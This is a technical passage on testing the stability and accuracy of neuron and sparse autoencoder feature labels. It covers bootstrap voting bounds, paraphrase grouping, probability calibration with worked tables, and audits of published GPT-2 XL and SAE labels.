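The paper prints two other formulas. The sum in the main text stops at K − k(S) − 1. The last line of the proof in the appendix stops there too, but also swaps p and 1 − p. Neither follows from the argument, because an intermediate step adds up the probabilities of c\* getting few votes when it needs those of c\* getting many. The differences are large for K = 100 and k(S) = 96:

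| Formula | Bound if p = 0.05 | Bound if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum up to k(S) − 1 | almost 1 | 0.003 |
| Main text | 0.26 | almost 0 |
| Appendix | almost 0 | 0.98 |

The main text's formula gives too weak a guarantee whenever the set has at least half the votes. For example, it guarantees nothing when all 100 runs agree. The appendix's formula can't be right, since it gives the strongest guarantee to a method that nearly always fails.

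### Shared data and an unknown gap

Even the corrected bound is too low. If each run had a 50% chance of being wrong, the bound on the chance of missing the right label would be below one in a billion billion. A hundred resamples can't justify that much certainty, because they all come from the same 10,000 images.

The theorem needs runs that are independent draws from the whole population of images, but the resamples are independent of one another only once the probing dataset is fixed. If that dataset strongly favours "river", nearly every resample will too. Suppose "bridge" and "river" are the only candidates, and "bridge" is right but loses on 36% of new datasets. The chance of "bridge" getting five votes or fewer out of 100 would be about one in 10³⁵ with independent runs, but it is about 2%, by a normal approximation, with resamples of a single dataset. The value of p is also too low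 for a resample, because resampling adds its own error to the sampling error already in the original dataset.

A 2% risk is still acceptable, and with two candidates and these settings the risk can't be much above 5%. It can be higher when many candidates are nearly tied, because the right label may then be one of many that get few votes. A tester could make the runs independent by splitting the 10,000 images into ten separate sets of 1,000, but each run would then be less accurate.

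The theorem also requires Δ, which a user has no way of knowing. For IoU, solving for p gives

p = 2|C| × e^(−nΔ²/2),

where |C| is the number of candidates and n is the number of images that count towards the score. With 1,000 candidates and the 520 images that count for "bridge", a p of 0.05 requires a gap of 0.20. That is more than the label's entire IoU, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful here.

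Estimating the gap from the data doesn't help either. If the leading label's measured score is more than 2r above all the others, that is enough to show it is the best without a vote. If the lead is smaller, the true gap could still be zero, so the tester can't justify the theorem's second assumption.

Statisticians have other ways to build a set that contains the best of many candidates. *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) reviews methods dating back to 1965, and *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) presents one that allows ties for first place. A simple version for labels needs no gap:

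1. Find the leading label on half of the images.
2. On the other half, compare every candidate with that leader, and drop those that score significantly worse in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

The best label drops out only if the test finds it worse than the leader, which happens at most about 5% of the time. The tester doesn't need to correct for the number of candidates, because wrongly dropping any other label does no harm. In the bridge example, the second half would contain about ten active images that fit only "bridge" and nine that fit only "river", so both labels would stay.

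### Results for Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect

Yan and colleagues tried Bootstrap Explanation on neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 100 resamples and a threshold of 95. Network Dissection was more stable than CLIP-Dissect and tended to give concrete labels. CLIP-Dissect gave more varied and abstract labels, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", but sometimes found a concept that Network Dissection missed, such as "birding" for neuron 89.

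Part of this difference may come from the lists of candidates. CLIP-Dissect can combine any list of words with any images, while Network Dissection needs images annotated with every concept on its list (*CLIP-Dissect*, 2022). A long list contains more near-synonyms that can split the vote. For a fairer comparison, Yan and colleagues also gave both methods the images and concepts of Broden, the dataset made for Network Dissection, and added two other networks. The table gives the average share of votes for the top label and the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of the runs.

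| Network | Top label's share, CLIP-Dissect | Top label's share, Network Dissection | Labels needed, CLIP-Dissect | Labels needed, Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% | 3.11 | 2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 91.3% | 5.93 | 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 27.8% | 5.61 | 6.99 |

The researchers suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses the location of a concept within the image. That may explain the results for the first two networks, but not why the order reverses for ConvNeXt-Base, where the top label is typically chosen in barely more than a quarter of the runs. A tester therefore can't assume that a method stable on one network will be stable on another.

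Resampling took little time in these experiments because the images went through the networks only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base with 1,198 candidate concepts, computing the activations took 212 seconds and the 100 resamples added 65 seconds. With 20,000 candidates, the activations took 278 seconds and the resamples added 349 seconds, more than doubling the total.

Resampling takes much more computation when a language model writes the labels, because every resample requires a new label. Testing 200 units with 100 resamples each means generating 20,000 labels, so for a large sparse autoencoder a tester can check only a sample of features. The tester should also remove duplicates from each resample before showing the strongest examples to the model. Each input appears in about 63% of resamples, often more than once, and the copies would take the place of other examples.

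### Why a stable label can still be wrong

A labeling method can make the same mistake in every resample. A concept missing from the candidate list stays missing, wrong annotations are copied along with their images, and a method that chooses labels by recall, P(concept | active), still tends to pick labels that are too broad.

A label can also describe a real pattern that exists only in one dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 neurons. In questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they mentioned people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Resampling the Quora questions would probably have given a label about songs nearly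 every time.

Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, counting equivalent descriptions as one. They also tested random directions in the network's activation space, which they had no reason to think were meaningful. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for sentences drawn at random. This is partly because BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the top sentences in almost any direction tend to have something in common. A consistent theme among the strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit represents a concept.

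### Changing the dataset, the labeling model or the prompt

Since resampling can't reveal these problems, a tester should also change other parts of the procedure. The clearest recent measurements come from *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), which labeled sparse autoencoder features of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. For each comparison, the researchers used roughly 160 to 270 features per model and changed one thing at a time:

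- the collection of text: two of general web text, one of Wikipedia articles and one of computer code
- the ten examples shown to the explainer, drawn five times from the 100 most strongly activating texts
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording, using three paraphrases of each label.

They used an embedding model to turn each label into a list of numbers, then compared the lists to measure how similar the labels were. They also measured the reliability of the labels' scores, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. Reliability is 1 if every feature keeps its score, and about 0 if a feature's scores are no more alike than scores from different features. The table gives the reliability for detection, in which a judge sorts activating from non-activating texts.

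| What changed | Label similarity, Pythia | Label similarity, Apertus | Score reliability, Pythia | Score reliability, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Explainer | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Examples shown | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Wording | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Changing the text collection or the explainer altered the labels more than drawing new examples did. The size of the difference is hard to judge, because two labels for unrelated features can also have a high similarity if both are short and written in the same style.

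Similar labels can get very different scores. For one Pythia feature, five draws of examples gave nearly identical labels, but their simulation scores, which measure the correlation between predicted and real activations, ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The researchers attribute this range to the texts used for scoring. Each detection score also came from only ten activating and ten other texts, so much of the unreliability may be sampling noise. A tester who sees a score change should compare the labels before concluding that the labeling method is unstable.

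Reliability across text collections may also be low because a feature really behaves differently in code than in encyclopedia articles. But reliability was also poor between the two collections of general web text, which should be similar.

*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* labeled the same 123 neurons using two annotated image datasets, ADE20K and Pascal, and its results include both kinds of change. Neuron 239 was labeled "pool-table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal, which is a real disagreement. Neuron 386 was labeled "autobus" with one and "bus" with the other, which is the same label under two names. The number of neurons with very different labels is 60 in the main text but 69, the figure quoted earlier, in the supplement.

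The prompt that asks for a label is another source of variation, which a tester can check by running several reasonable prompts on the same examples. It helps to first repeat the original procedure unchanged a few times, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If two runs on different resamples agree 45% of the time, and two runs on identical examples also agree only 45%, the instability comes from the language model, and collecting more images won't reduce it.

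### Counting paraphrases as one label

All of these comparisons require a rule for when two labels are the same. Suppose a language model's 100 votes include 31 for "bridges", 27 for "bridge structures", 20 for "rivers" and 13 for "river scenes". The leading label has 31% of the votes, but 58% once the two bridge labels are combined. Synonyms also break the theorem's second assumption, because two names for the same concept score almost equally, leaving almost no gap between first and second place.

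The simplest solution is to make the model choose from a fixed list. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), which studies how language models explain their own decisions, found that giving the model the names of the possible reasons made its explanations more reproducible, because it could no longer reword them. For neuron labels, however, the list may not include the right concept.

A tester can instead group free-form labels by meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a standard procedure for grouping a language model's answers. A second model compares each new answer with the existing groups and adds it to one only if each text implies the other. Otherwise, the answer starts a new group. The share of answers in each group then replaces the share with each exact wording. To apply this to labels, a tester should first turn them into sentences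 such as "The image shows a bridge". "The image shows a suspension bridge" would go in a separate group, because it implies the first sentence but isn't implied by it. The two should be separate because the narrower label makes a different claim about the unit.

This rule is stricter than most people's idea of a paraphrase. Among the sentence pairs annotated for *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), only 64% of the paraphrases implied each other, while 94% of the pairs that implied each other were paraphrases. The rule therefore seldom combines labels that differ in meaning, but it can separate labels that mean the same thing and make a method look less stable than it is. Labels can instead be grouped by embedding similarity. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), both approaches came fairly close to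 how people grouped answers to questions, and neither was clearly better.

A label is a claim about which inputs activate a unit, so a tester can also compare two labels by the inputs they fit. A judge applies both labels to the same inputs, and the tester counts them as the same label if the two sets of matching inputs have a high IoU, say 0.9. The inputs must include some that fit only one of the labels, or "bridge" and "river" could look like paraphrases.

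## Turning activations and scores into calibrated probabilities

Suppose repeated runs keep choosing "bridge" as the unit's label. Someone who uses the label may still want to know any of three probabilities:

- the probability that an image shows a bridge, given how strongly it activates the unit
- the probability that a judge is right about whether an image fits the label
- the probability that "bridge" is the right label, given its score.

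Probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that claims given a probability of 80% are true about 80% of the time. Calibrating one of these three probabilities doesn't calibrate the others. For example, if a unit responds to steel lattices, "bridge" is the wrong label, but a tester can still measure how often the images that activate it strongly show a bridge.

### Strong and weak activations

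Of the 500 images that activate the bridge unit, 80 show a bridge, so an image that activates the unit has a 16% chance of showing one. This figure is an average over strong and weak activations. In the earlier threshold example, 100 images activated the unit above 5, and 60 of them (60%) showed a bridge. Of the 400 images with weaker activations, 20 (5%) showed one.

| Activation | Images | Bridges | Probability of a bridge | 95% Wilson interval |
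|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 60 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| Weak | 400 | 20 | 5% | 3% to 8% |
| Inactive | 9,500 | 20 | 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.3% |

The overall figure of 16% is far too low for a strong activation and three times too high for a weak one.

More levels would give more detail, but each level needs enough images. Splitting the strong activations into ten groups would leave ten images in each, and the interval for six bridges out of ten is 31% to 83%. A tester can instead fit a curve. Logistic regression assumes that the log odds are linear in the activation, α + β × activation, so only two numbers need estimating. Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the activation rises. Both fail for a unit that responds moderately to bridges and strongly to cranes, because the probability of a bridge rises and then falls as the activation increases.

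### Checking the probabilities on new images

The probabilities in the table match the 10,000 images by construction, so checking them requires new images. Suppose another 10,000 images from the same source also produce 100 strong and 400 weak activations, this time with bridges in 52 of the strong cases and 28 of the weak ones.

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the forecast probability. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Here the strong activations fall below the diagonal (60% forecast, 52% observed), and the weak ones fall slightly above it (5% forecast, 7% observed).

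The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of images in each group, or bin:

ECE = Σ (n_m/N) × |observed frequency − average forecast| = (100/500) × 0.08 + (400/500) × 0.02 = 0.032,

where n_m is the number of images in bin m and N is the total. Even if 60% and 5% were exactly right, chance would produce an average ECE of about 0.015 in samples of this size, so 0.032 is only weak evidence that the forecasts are off.

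A forecast can have an ECE of zero without being useful. On the original 500 active images, forecasting 16% for every image has an ECE of zero, and so does forecasting 60% for strong activations and 5% for weak ones. The Brier score distinguishes the two by averaging (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the image shows a bridge and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and the single forecast scores 0.134 while the two-level one scores 0.086.

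Rare concepts distort the ECE much as they distort accuracy. Suppose a tool misreads the unit's 4.2% false-activation rate as a 95.8% chance of a bridge. If its forecasts for the inactive images are right, its ECE is 0.80 on the active images but only 0.04 on all 10,000. Bins of equal width can also hide errors. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such bins for predictions of people's decisions. With ten of them, the weak and inactive images here would share the lowest bin. A forecast of 0.2% for the weak activations would be 25 times too low, but the gap for that bin would be only about 0.2 percentage points. For neuron labels, it is safer to calculate the ECE on active images alone, with a separate bin for each activation level.

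### When bridges become more common

The probabilities apply only to collections in which about 1% of images show a bridge. To adjust them, a tester can calculate a likelihood ratio for each level, which is P(level | bridge) / P(level | no bridge):

- strong: (60/100) / (40/9,900) = 148.5
- weak: (20/100) / (380/9,900) = 5.2
- inactive: (20/100) / (9,480/9,900) = 0.21.

The odds of a bridge after seeing the activation are the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio. If 5% of images show a bridge, the odds start at 5/95. A strong activation raises them to 7.8, a probability of 89%, and a weak one raises them to 0.27, a probability of about 22%.

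| Images that show a bridge | Strong activation | Weak activation | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 20 | 89% | 22% | 1.1% |

The calculation assumes that only the share of images with bridges changes. Images with bridges must produce strong and weak activations in the same proportions as before, and so must images without them. If the new collection contains more construction sites, and cranes double the share of bridgeless images that activate the unit strongly, the 89% drops to 80%. A similar change occurred in real data for the buffet neuron, whose false-activation rate at the 20% threshold was about twice as high on ADE20K as on the Google images. The conversion comes from standard statistics rather than from research on neuron labels, so a tester should check the results on a sample from the new collection.

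### Activation levels in real features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, measured how the probability that a token is Arabic script varies with the activation of a sparse autoencoder feature in a one-layer language model. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. This share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

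Even the weakest activations are strong evidence of Arabic script, raising its probability from 0.13% to 25%. But a detector based on them would work poorly in text with less Arabic. If the script were ten times rarer, the same likelihood ratios would give a probability of about 3% for the weakest activations and 83% for those above 5.

The researchers could measure this because software can recognise Arabic characters. The approach worked less well for other features. Their rule for DNA sequences accepted only strings of A, T, C and G, so it missed sequences containing spaces. In nearly all the sampled cases where the rule and the DNA feature disagreed, the feature was right, so a probability based on that rule would be too low. Calibration can't correct for bad annotations because it uses them as the ground truth.

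Software can't recognise more abstract concepts so easily. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade roughly 1,000 activations for each of four Claude 3 Sonnet features. The forum post *How Many Features are Active at Once?* quotes their scale, which runs from 0 (the feature is completely irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). The strong activations all received high grades. However, the researchers chose these features because they were straightforward to interpret, and checked only some of the grades by hand.

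The post's author concluded from the grades for weaker activations that features are trustworthy only above an activation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, which few activations reach. Another post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, makes the same criticism of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. By Anthropic's grading, the feature's median activation is irrelevant to the bridge. The second post's author estimates by eye that the label fits fewer than 10% of activations, and suggests that Anthropic publish the share of activations in each range.

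That suggestion would help, because a user who knows only that strong activations fit the label can't tell how often the feature activates strongly. Averages over activation levels can also mislead. In the 2023 study, a human annotator graded 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons, spaced evenly between zero and each unit's maximum. Higher ranges fitted the proposed interpretations better. Sampling the whole range avoids judging a feature by its top examples alone, but it gives the few strongest activations as much weight as the many weak ones. For the bridge unit, weighting the two levels equally gives an average of 32.5%, about twice the true figure of 16%.

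Whether weak activations matter depends on how someone uses the label. Bricken and colleagues argue that larger activations have larger effects on the model's predictions, and they weight activations by strength in one of their analyses. Suppose the bridge unit's strong activations average 10 and its weak ones average 1, and that within each group, bridge images have the same average activation as other images. Then about 44% of the unit's total activation falls on bridges. That percentage may be a better guide to the unit's influence on the network, but it isn't the chance that an image shows a bridge.

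A strong activation may have a large effect on the model's output for that input, while many weaker ones have a larger effect in total. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that the highest activation range accounts for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs causing lower activations are often very different from those causing high ones. These results concern neurons, so the balance between strong and weak activations may differ for sparse autoencoder features.

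More recent work shows that weak activations can be unreliable even when the annotations are perfect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data with planted features, so they knew exactly when each feature was present. When they made the features' strength more variable, F1 fell for every type of autoencoder they tested. They attribute this to weak occurrences, which are hard to tell apart from the noise that overlapping features create. The same problem could explain part of the pattern in Anthropic's studies.

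### Confidence in a judge's verdict

A language model can attach a confidence to each verdict, and a tester can check these figures against how often the verdicts are right. Suppose a model judge reports 90% confidence in each of 200 verdicts, but people who check them agree with only 150. Verdicts at that confidence are right 75% of the time, so the tester can use 75% for them in future.

This check should cover "yes" and "no" verdicts separately, because a judge can be reliable on one but not the other. For example, the 11% error rate in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* applies only to a judge's zero scores.

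Calibration also depends on the base rate. In the earlier detection example, a "yes" from the judge multiplied the odds by nine on both a balanced test and ordinary text, but it was right 90% of the time on the balanced test and only 0.9% of the time on ordinary text. A judge that looks well calibrated on a balanced test can therefore be far too confident on ordinary text.

Human ratings can also produce probabilities if several votes are combined with Bayes' rule, as in the correction described earlier. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) uses such a correction with three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, and reports an expected error in the correlation of about 25% with a uniform prior or 20% with priors from SigLIP. These figures describe the error in a label's score, not the calibration of the probabilities. To test calibration, the tester would take all the images that the formula gives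 a probability of about 31% and check whether about 31% of them show the concept.

A judge can be well calibrated without using the label at all. If a unit is active on 5% of images, a judge that forecasts a 5% chance of activation for every image is calibrated but useless. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* tests how much explanations add to a model that predicts people's decisions from a text and an explanation of it, by training a second version on the texts alone. Someone testing a neuron label can likewise compare the judge's Brier scores with and without the label.

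Simulated activations need calibration as well if anyone is to take their values literally. *NeuronScope* (2026) scores labels by the correlation between predicted and real activations, as Bills and colleagues did. Correlation stays the same if every prediction is ten times too large, so even a perfect score doesn't mean that a predicted 8 corresponds to a real 8. The standard correction is a straight line fitted by least squares:

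calibrated activation = μ_a + r × (σ_a/σ_s) × (s − μ_s),

where s is the simulated activation, r is the correlation, and μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the real (a) and simulated (s) activations. Suppose the real activations have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, the simulated ones have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.5, and r is 0.8. A simulated activation of 10 then becomes 5.6. The correction leaves the correlation unchanged, and 36% of the variance (1 − r²) remains unexplained. The tester should estimate these quantities on ordinary text, because a top-and-random sample would distort all of them.

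The scale of the simulated activations matters most in ablation scoring, where a tester replaces the network's real activations with the simulated ones and compares the network's behaviour. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues regarded ablation scoring as the gold standard and used correlation as a proxy for it. Oikarinen and Weng use two parameters to set the scale of their simulated activations for this test.

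### From a label's score to the chance that it is right

For Bills and colleagues, a score of 0.8 meant that, according to GPT-4, the label accounted for most of the behaviour in a neuron's top activations. It doesn't mean that the label has an 80% chance of being right. Huang and colleagues tested the highest-scoring of these labels and measured a precision, P(active | concept), of only 0.64. This precision measures how well the labels predict activations, so it isn't the probability that a label is right either.

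To calculate such a probability, a tester needs units whose right labels are already known, such as the output neurons of a classifier:

1. Decide what counts as right, such as an exact match with the neuron's class.
2. Label and score the units with the same method, dataset and list of candidates that will be used on the unknown units.
3. Group the winning labels by score, and record what share of each group is right.
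4. Test those shares on units that played no part in the calculation.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 output neurons, half of them for fitting the probabilities and half for testing them:

| Score of the winning label | Right in the fitting half | Probability | Right in the testing half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 20 of 100 | 20% | 25 of 110 (23%) |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 120 of 200 | 60% | 112 of 190 (59%) |
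| Above 0.6 | 180 of 200 | 90% | 176 of 200 (88%) |

The expected calibration error (ECE) on the test half is 0.018, so the probabilities are well calibrated for output neurons. The number of candidates searched has to stay the same, because a score of 0.6 is weaker evidence when it is the best of 20,000 than when it is the best of ten.

This is the usual way to calibrate any classifier's scores, and earlier work on neuron labels did part of it. Oikarinen and colleagues tuned settings such as activation thresholds on 5% of their units of known function, then tested on the other 95% whether the scores ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. That test doesn't require calibrated scores, because halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged but halve any probability read directly from the scores.

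Hidden neurons are probably harder to label than output neurons, because training doesn't tie them to a named class on the list of candidates. If fewer labels are right to begin with, a label with a given score is less likely to be right. In the example, 320 of the 500 labels in the fitting half were right, or 64%. If the same method is right for only 20% of hidden neurons, and right and wrong labels each keep the same distribution of scores, the likelihood ratio for a score above 0.6 is still (180/320)/(20/180), or about 5.1, but the chance that such a label is right falls from 90% to 56%. Nobody knows what share of hidden neurons the method labels correctly, so it is better to report this probability for several plausible shares than to choose one.

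A tester can make output neurons more like hidden ones by deleting the correct class from the list of candidate labels for some of them. The top-scoring label is then wrong, and its score shows how high a wrong label can score when the right one is missing. Adding broader categories and near-synonyms to the list also makes the test harder, but the tester must then decide whether "small bird" is a correct label for a goldfinch neuron.

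Artificial units are another option. The standard version of SynthSAEBench has 16,384 planted features. Some tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a broader feature is present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train autoencoders with 4,096 units on this data, then treat each unit as a detector for the planted feature whose direction is closest to its own. The best type of autoencoder reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Classifiers trained directly to detect the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.97, so the data contained information that the autoencoders didn't fully separate. When more units were allowed to be active at once, they detected more occurrences of their planted features, but a smaller share of their activations was correct.

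This data could show how often the planted feature with the highest score for a unit is also the closest to it in direction. A tester couldn't use it to check a label's wording, because the planted features have no names. They could instead compare labels with the written descriptions of the artificial functions in FIND, a benchmark that Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in 2023.

Probabilities calibrated on artificial units could still be too high for real ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a best case, in which every feature is a direction in activation space, and warn that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include. Even the rarest planted features, which occur in about one sample in 2,000, are far more common than the average feature in Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder. A score that performs badly on planted features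 is unlikely to do better on real ones, but a 90% probability measured on planted features may not hold for a real feature.

For real hidden units, a tester can at least check a random sample of their labels by hand. The calibration from output neurons might predict that 56% of the high-scoring labels are right, while careful testing on new inputs confirms only 15 of 50. The Wilson interval for 15 of 50 is 19% to 44%, so the calibration would be too optimistic, and 30% would be a better estimate for the remaining high-scoring labels.

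## How accurate published labels for language models prove to be

In 2023, Bills and colleagues published labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, each with a simulation score. Other groups have since labeled sparse autoencoder features in newer models. A few studies have tested samples of these labels, with results ranging from nearly perfect to very poor, partly because the studies measure different things.

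### The 2023 audit of GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels, drawn at random from the about 1,700 (the top 0.6%) that had a simulation score of at least 0.8. They built two sets of test sentences for each label. For the first, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences around words that fit the label. For the second, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fit the label. For labels about spelling, a program made this decision instead.

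The labels had an average precision, P(active | concept), of 0.64, an average recall, P(concept | active), of 0.50, and an average F1 of 0.56. On average, therefore, more than a third of the inputs that fit a label did not activate its neuron. The labels carried some information, since labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00. Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

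These figures don't describe ordinary text. The researchers removed ambiguous sentences. This probably helped vague labels, and more than 30% of the published labels contain "related to". Their recall formula also pools both sets of sentences, so the result depends on the size of each set. Suppose we test the bridge unit the same way with 20 images of bridges and 20 images that activate the unit. About 16 of the first 20 activate it, and about 3 of the second 20 show a bridge. The pooled recall is (16 + 3)/(16 + 20) = 0.53, although only 16% of the unit's activations fall on bridges.

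The correlation between a label's original score and its F1 was −0.1, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.21 to 0.01 for 300 labels. All these labels scored at least 0.8, so the audit can't show whether the score separates good labels from bad ones over its whole range. But above 0.8, a higher score was no reason to trust a label more, partly because the original test used top-and-random sampling, which usually misses labels that are too broad.

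### What the GPT-2 XL labels got wrong

To test a neuron labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "the pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" and the same sentence with "drastic". The neuron responded about as strongly to large changes as to small ones, so a label about the size of a change might have been more accurate. Among 100 labels whose neurons activated on inputs the label did not describe, the researchers found at least six that involved opposites of this kind.

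The "days of the week" neuron from the first section depended on context. It also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days that failed to activate it did not follow "on". This correction is still incomplete, because the neuron activated on "every Wednesday evening". In most other cases, the extra activations were unrelated to the label but formed a coherent concept of their own, as you would expect from a polysemantic neuron.

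The researchers also tried to predict a label's concept from several neurons at once. They chose neurons with similar labels and trained a linear probe on their activations to detect the concept. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a cut-off.

| Neurons in the probe | F1, neurons with similar labels | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
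| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

When a probe used 16 neurons, choosing them by label hardly improved how well it detected a concept. A probe's success at detecting a concept is therefore poor evidence that its neurons' labels are right.

In the causal test mentioned earlier, neurons chosen by label changed the model's output about as much as random neurons on most tasks.

### Testing labels with text patterns

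A program can check a label on millions of passages with far less computation than a language model needs, but someone must first express the concept as a pattern of tokens.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* does this with an improved version of Neuron2Graph, a method that Alex Foote and colleagues introduced in 2023. It derives patterns from a feature's activations, without using a label:

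1. Draw up to 16 random passages that activate the feature.
2. Cut tokens from the start of each passage to find the shortest ending that still activates the feature at least half as strongly as before.
3. Replace each remaining token in turn with a padding token, which has no content. If the feature still activates, that position becomes a wildcard that any token can fill.
4. Add a padding token at the start to check whether the feature depends on the position of the words in the passage.

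For the "don't stop" feature, this should produce "don't stop" and "can't stop" instead of the single word "stop". The researchers measured recall on up to 16 other activating passages, and precision on text that matches the patterns. One feature they show had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

A feature can score low on this test and still have a good label. For example, "sarcasm" might perfectly describe a feature that responds to sarcasm, but no short list of phrases would match it. A high score can also be trivial. In one autoencoder, each token activated 512 of the 2,048 features, so the average feature was active on a quarter of all tokens. The researchers point out that very dense features are easy to match.

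The informal check in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* starts from the label instead. The researchers wanted to explain how a neural network tells AI-written text from human text, so they used a small language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to label sparse autoencoder features. Language models then turned some of the labels into regular expressions (search patterns for text). By this test, about half the labels had an F1 of at least 0.995, and the rest were too broad.

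This result is much better than the 2023 audit's, but it comes from an informal check described in one paragraph. The researchers don't say how many features they checked or how they chose them. Many of the most influential features in their detectors were also very simple, such as one for the word "thorough" and one for an opening square bracket in a list, both of which a regular expression can match exactly.

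Other labels are harder to turn into regular expressions. One describes the word "see" when a reviewer uses it to direct the reader elsewhere. If the regular expression matches every "see", the label will look too broad even if it is accurate. Someone repeating this check should read a sample of the matches that don't activate the feature and record whether they fit the label.

The paper nevertheless claims in its conclusion that the labels have high precision and high recall, based on experiments in which a language model rewrote documents to remove the labeled features. Removing a feature tended to change the detector's output in the expected direction, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.81 between the expected and actual effects. But the experiments don't measure how often a label fits text where the feature is inactive.

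### One label for many features

An accurate label may fit many other features too. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* counts how often people gave the same label to different features. It uses 722 features that Samuel Marks and colleagues had labeled by hand for a study of how features work together. The features come from the language models Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M.

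The 722 features had only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone described 101 features. The annotators' notes show that these features differed. For example, some responded to plural nouns mainly in scientific text, and others helped predict the words "are" or "were".

The study also expresses this overlap in bits. Picking out one of 722 features takes 9.50 bits (log₂ 722), and the labels supply 6.65 on average. That leaves someone who reads a label 2.85 bits short, which is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features (2^2.85).

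These numbers probably don't apply to sparse autoencoder features in general. The most common labels nearly all concern singular and plural words or gender, so the annotators evidently didn't draw the features at random. The collection has 470 features from one model and 277 from the other, or 746 after removing one duplicate, but the paper analyses only 722 and doesn't explain why.

The labels are also human-written. The study predicts that automatic labels will overlap even more but doesn't test this. Automatic labels are often longer, so exact repeats may be rarer, but some labels could still be paraphrases of others. A tester would have to group the labels by meaning before counting them.

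### The discrimination score

The study's discrimination score is the comparison between similar features mentioned earlier. For a feature f, the full procedure is:

1. Record which texts in a large collection activate each feature.
2. Find the k features most similar to f. Similarity here is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two sets of activating texts.
3. For each similar feature g, draw m pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates f but not g, and the other activates g but not f.
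4. Give a judge the label of f, and ask for the probability that each text activates the feature.
5. Calculate the share of pairs in which the text that activates f gets the higher probability, and average this share over the k similar features.

A score of 1 means the label always separates f from the features most like it, while guessing would give 0.5. Ties should count as half, but the published formula counts them as zero, so a judge that always assigns both texts the same probability would produce a score of 0.

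Suppose features f and g are each active on 1,000 texts, 950 of them shared, and the label "bridge" fits all 1,050 texts that activate either feature. For f, the label's recall is 1.00, its precision is 1,000/1,050 = 0.95, and its F1 is 0.98. But the label fits both texts in every pair equally well, so its discrimination score is 0.5. A label such as "suspension bridge" might distinguish the features, if that is how the 50 texts that activate only f differ from the 50 that activate only g.

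The discrimination score measures the same kinds of error as precision and recall, but it focuses on mistakes that involve similar features, which may be too rare to lower precision or recall much. A label that fits exactly the texts that activate f also separates f from every other feature, so a careful judge will give it a score of 1. A low score therefore means that precision or recall is also below 1.

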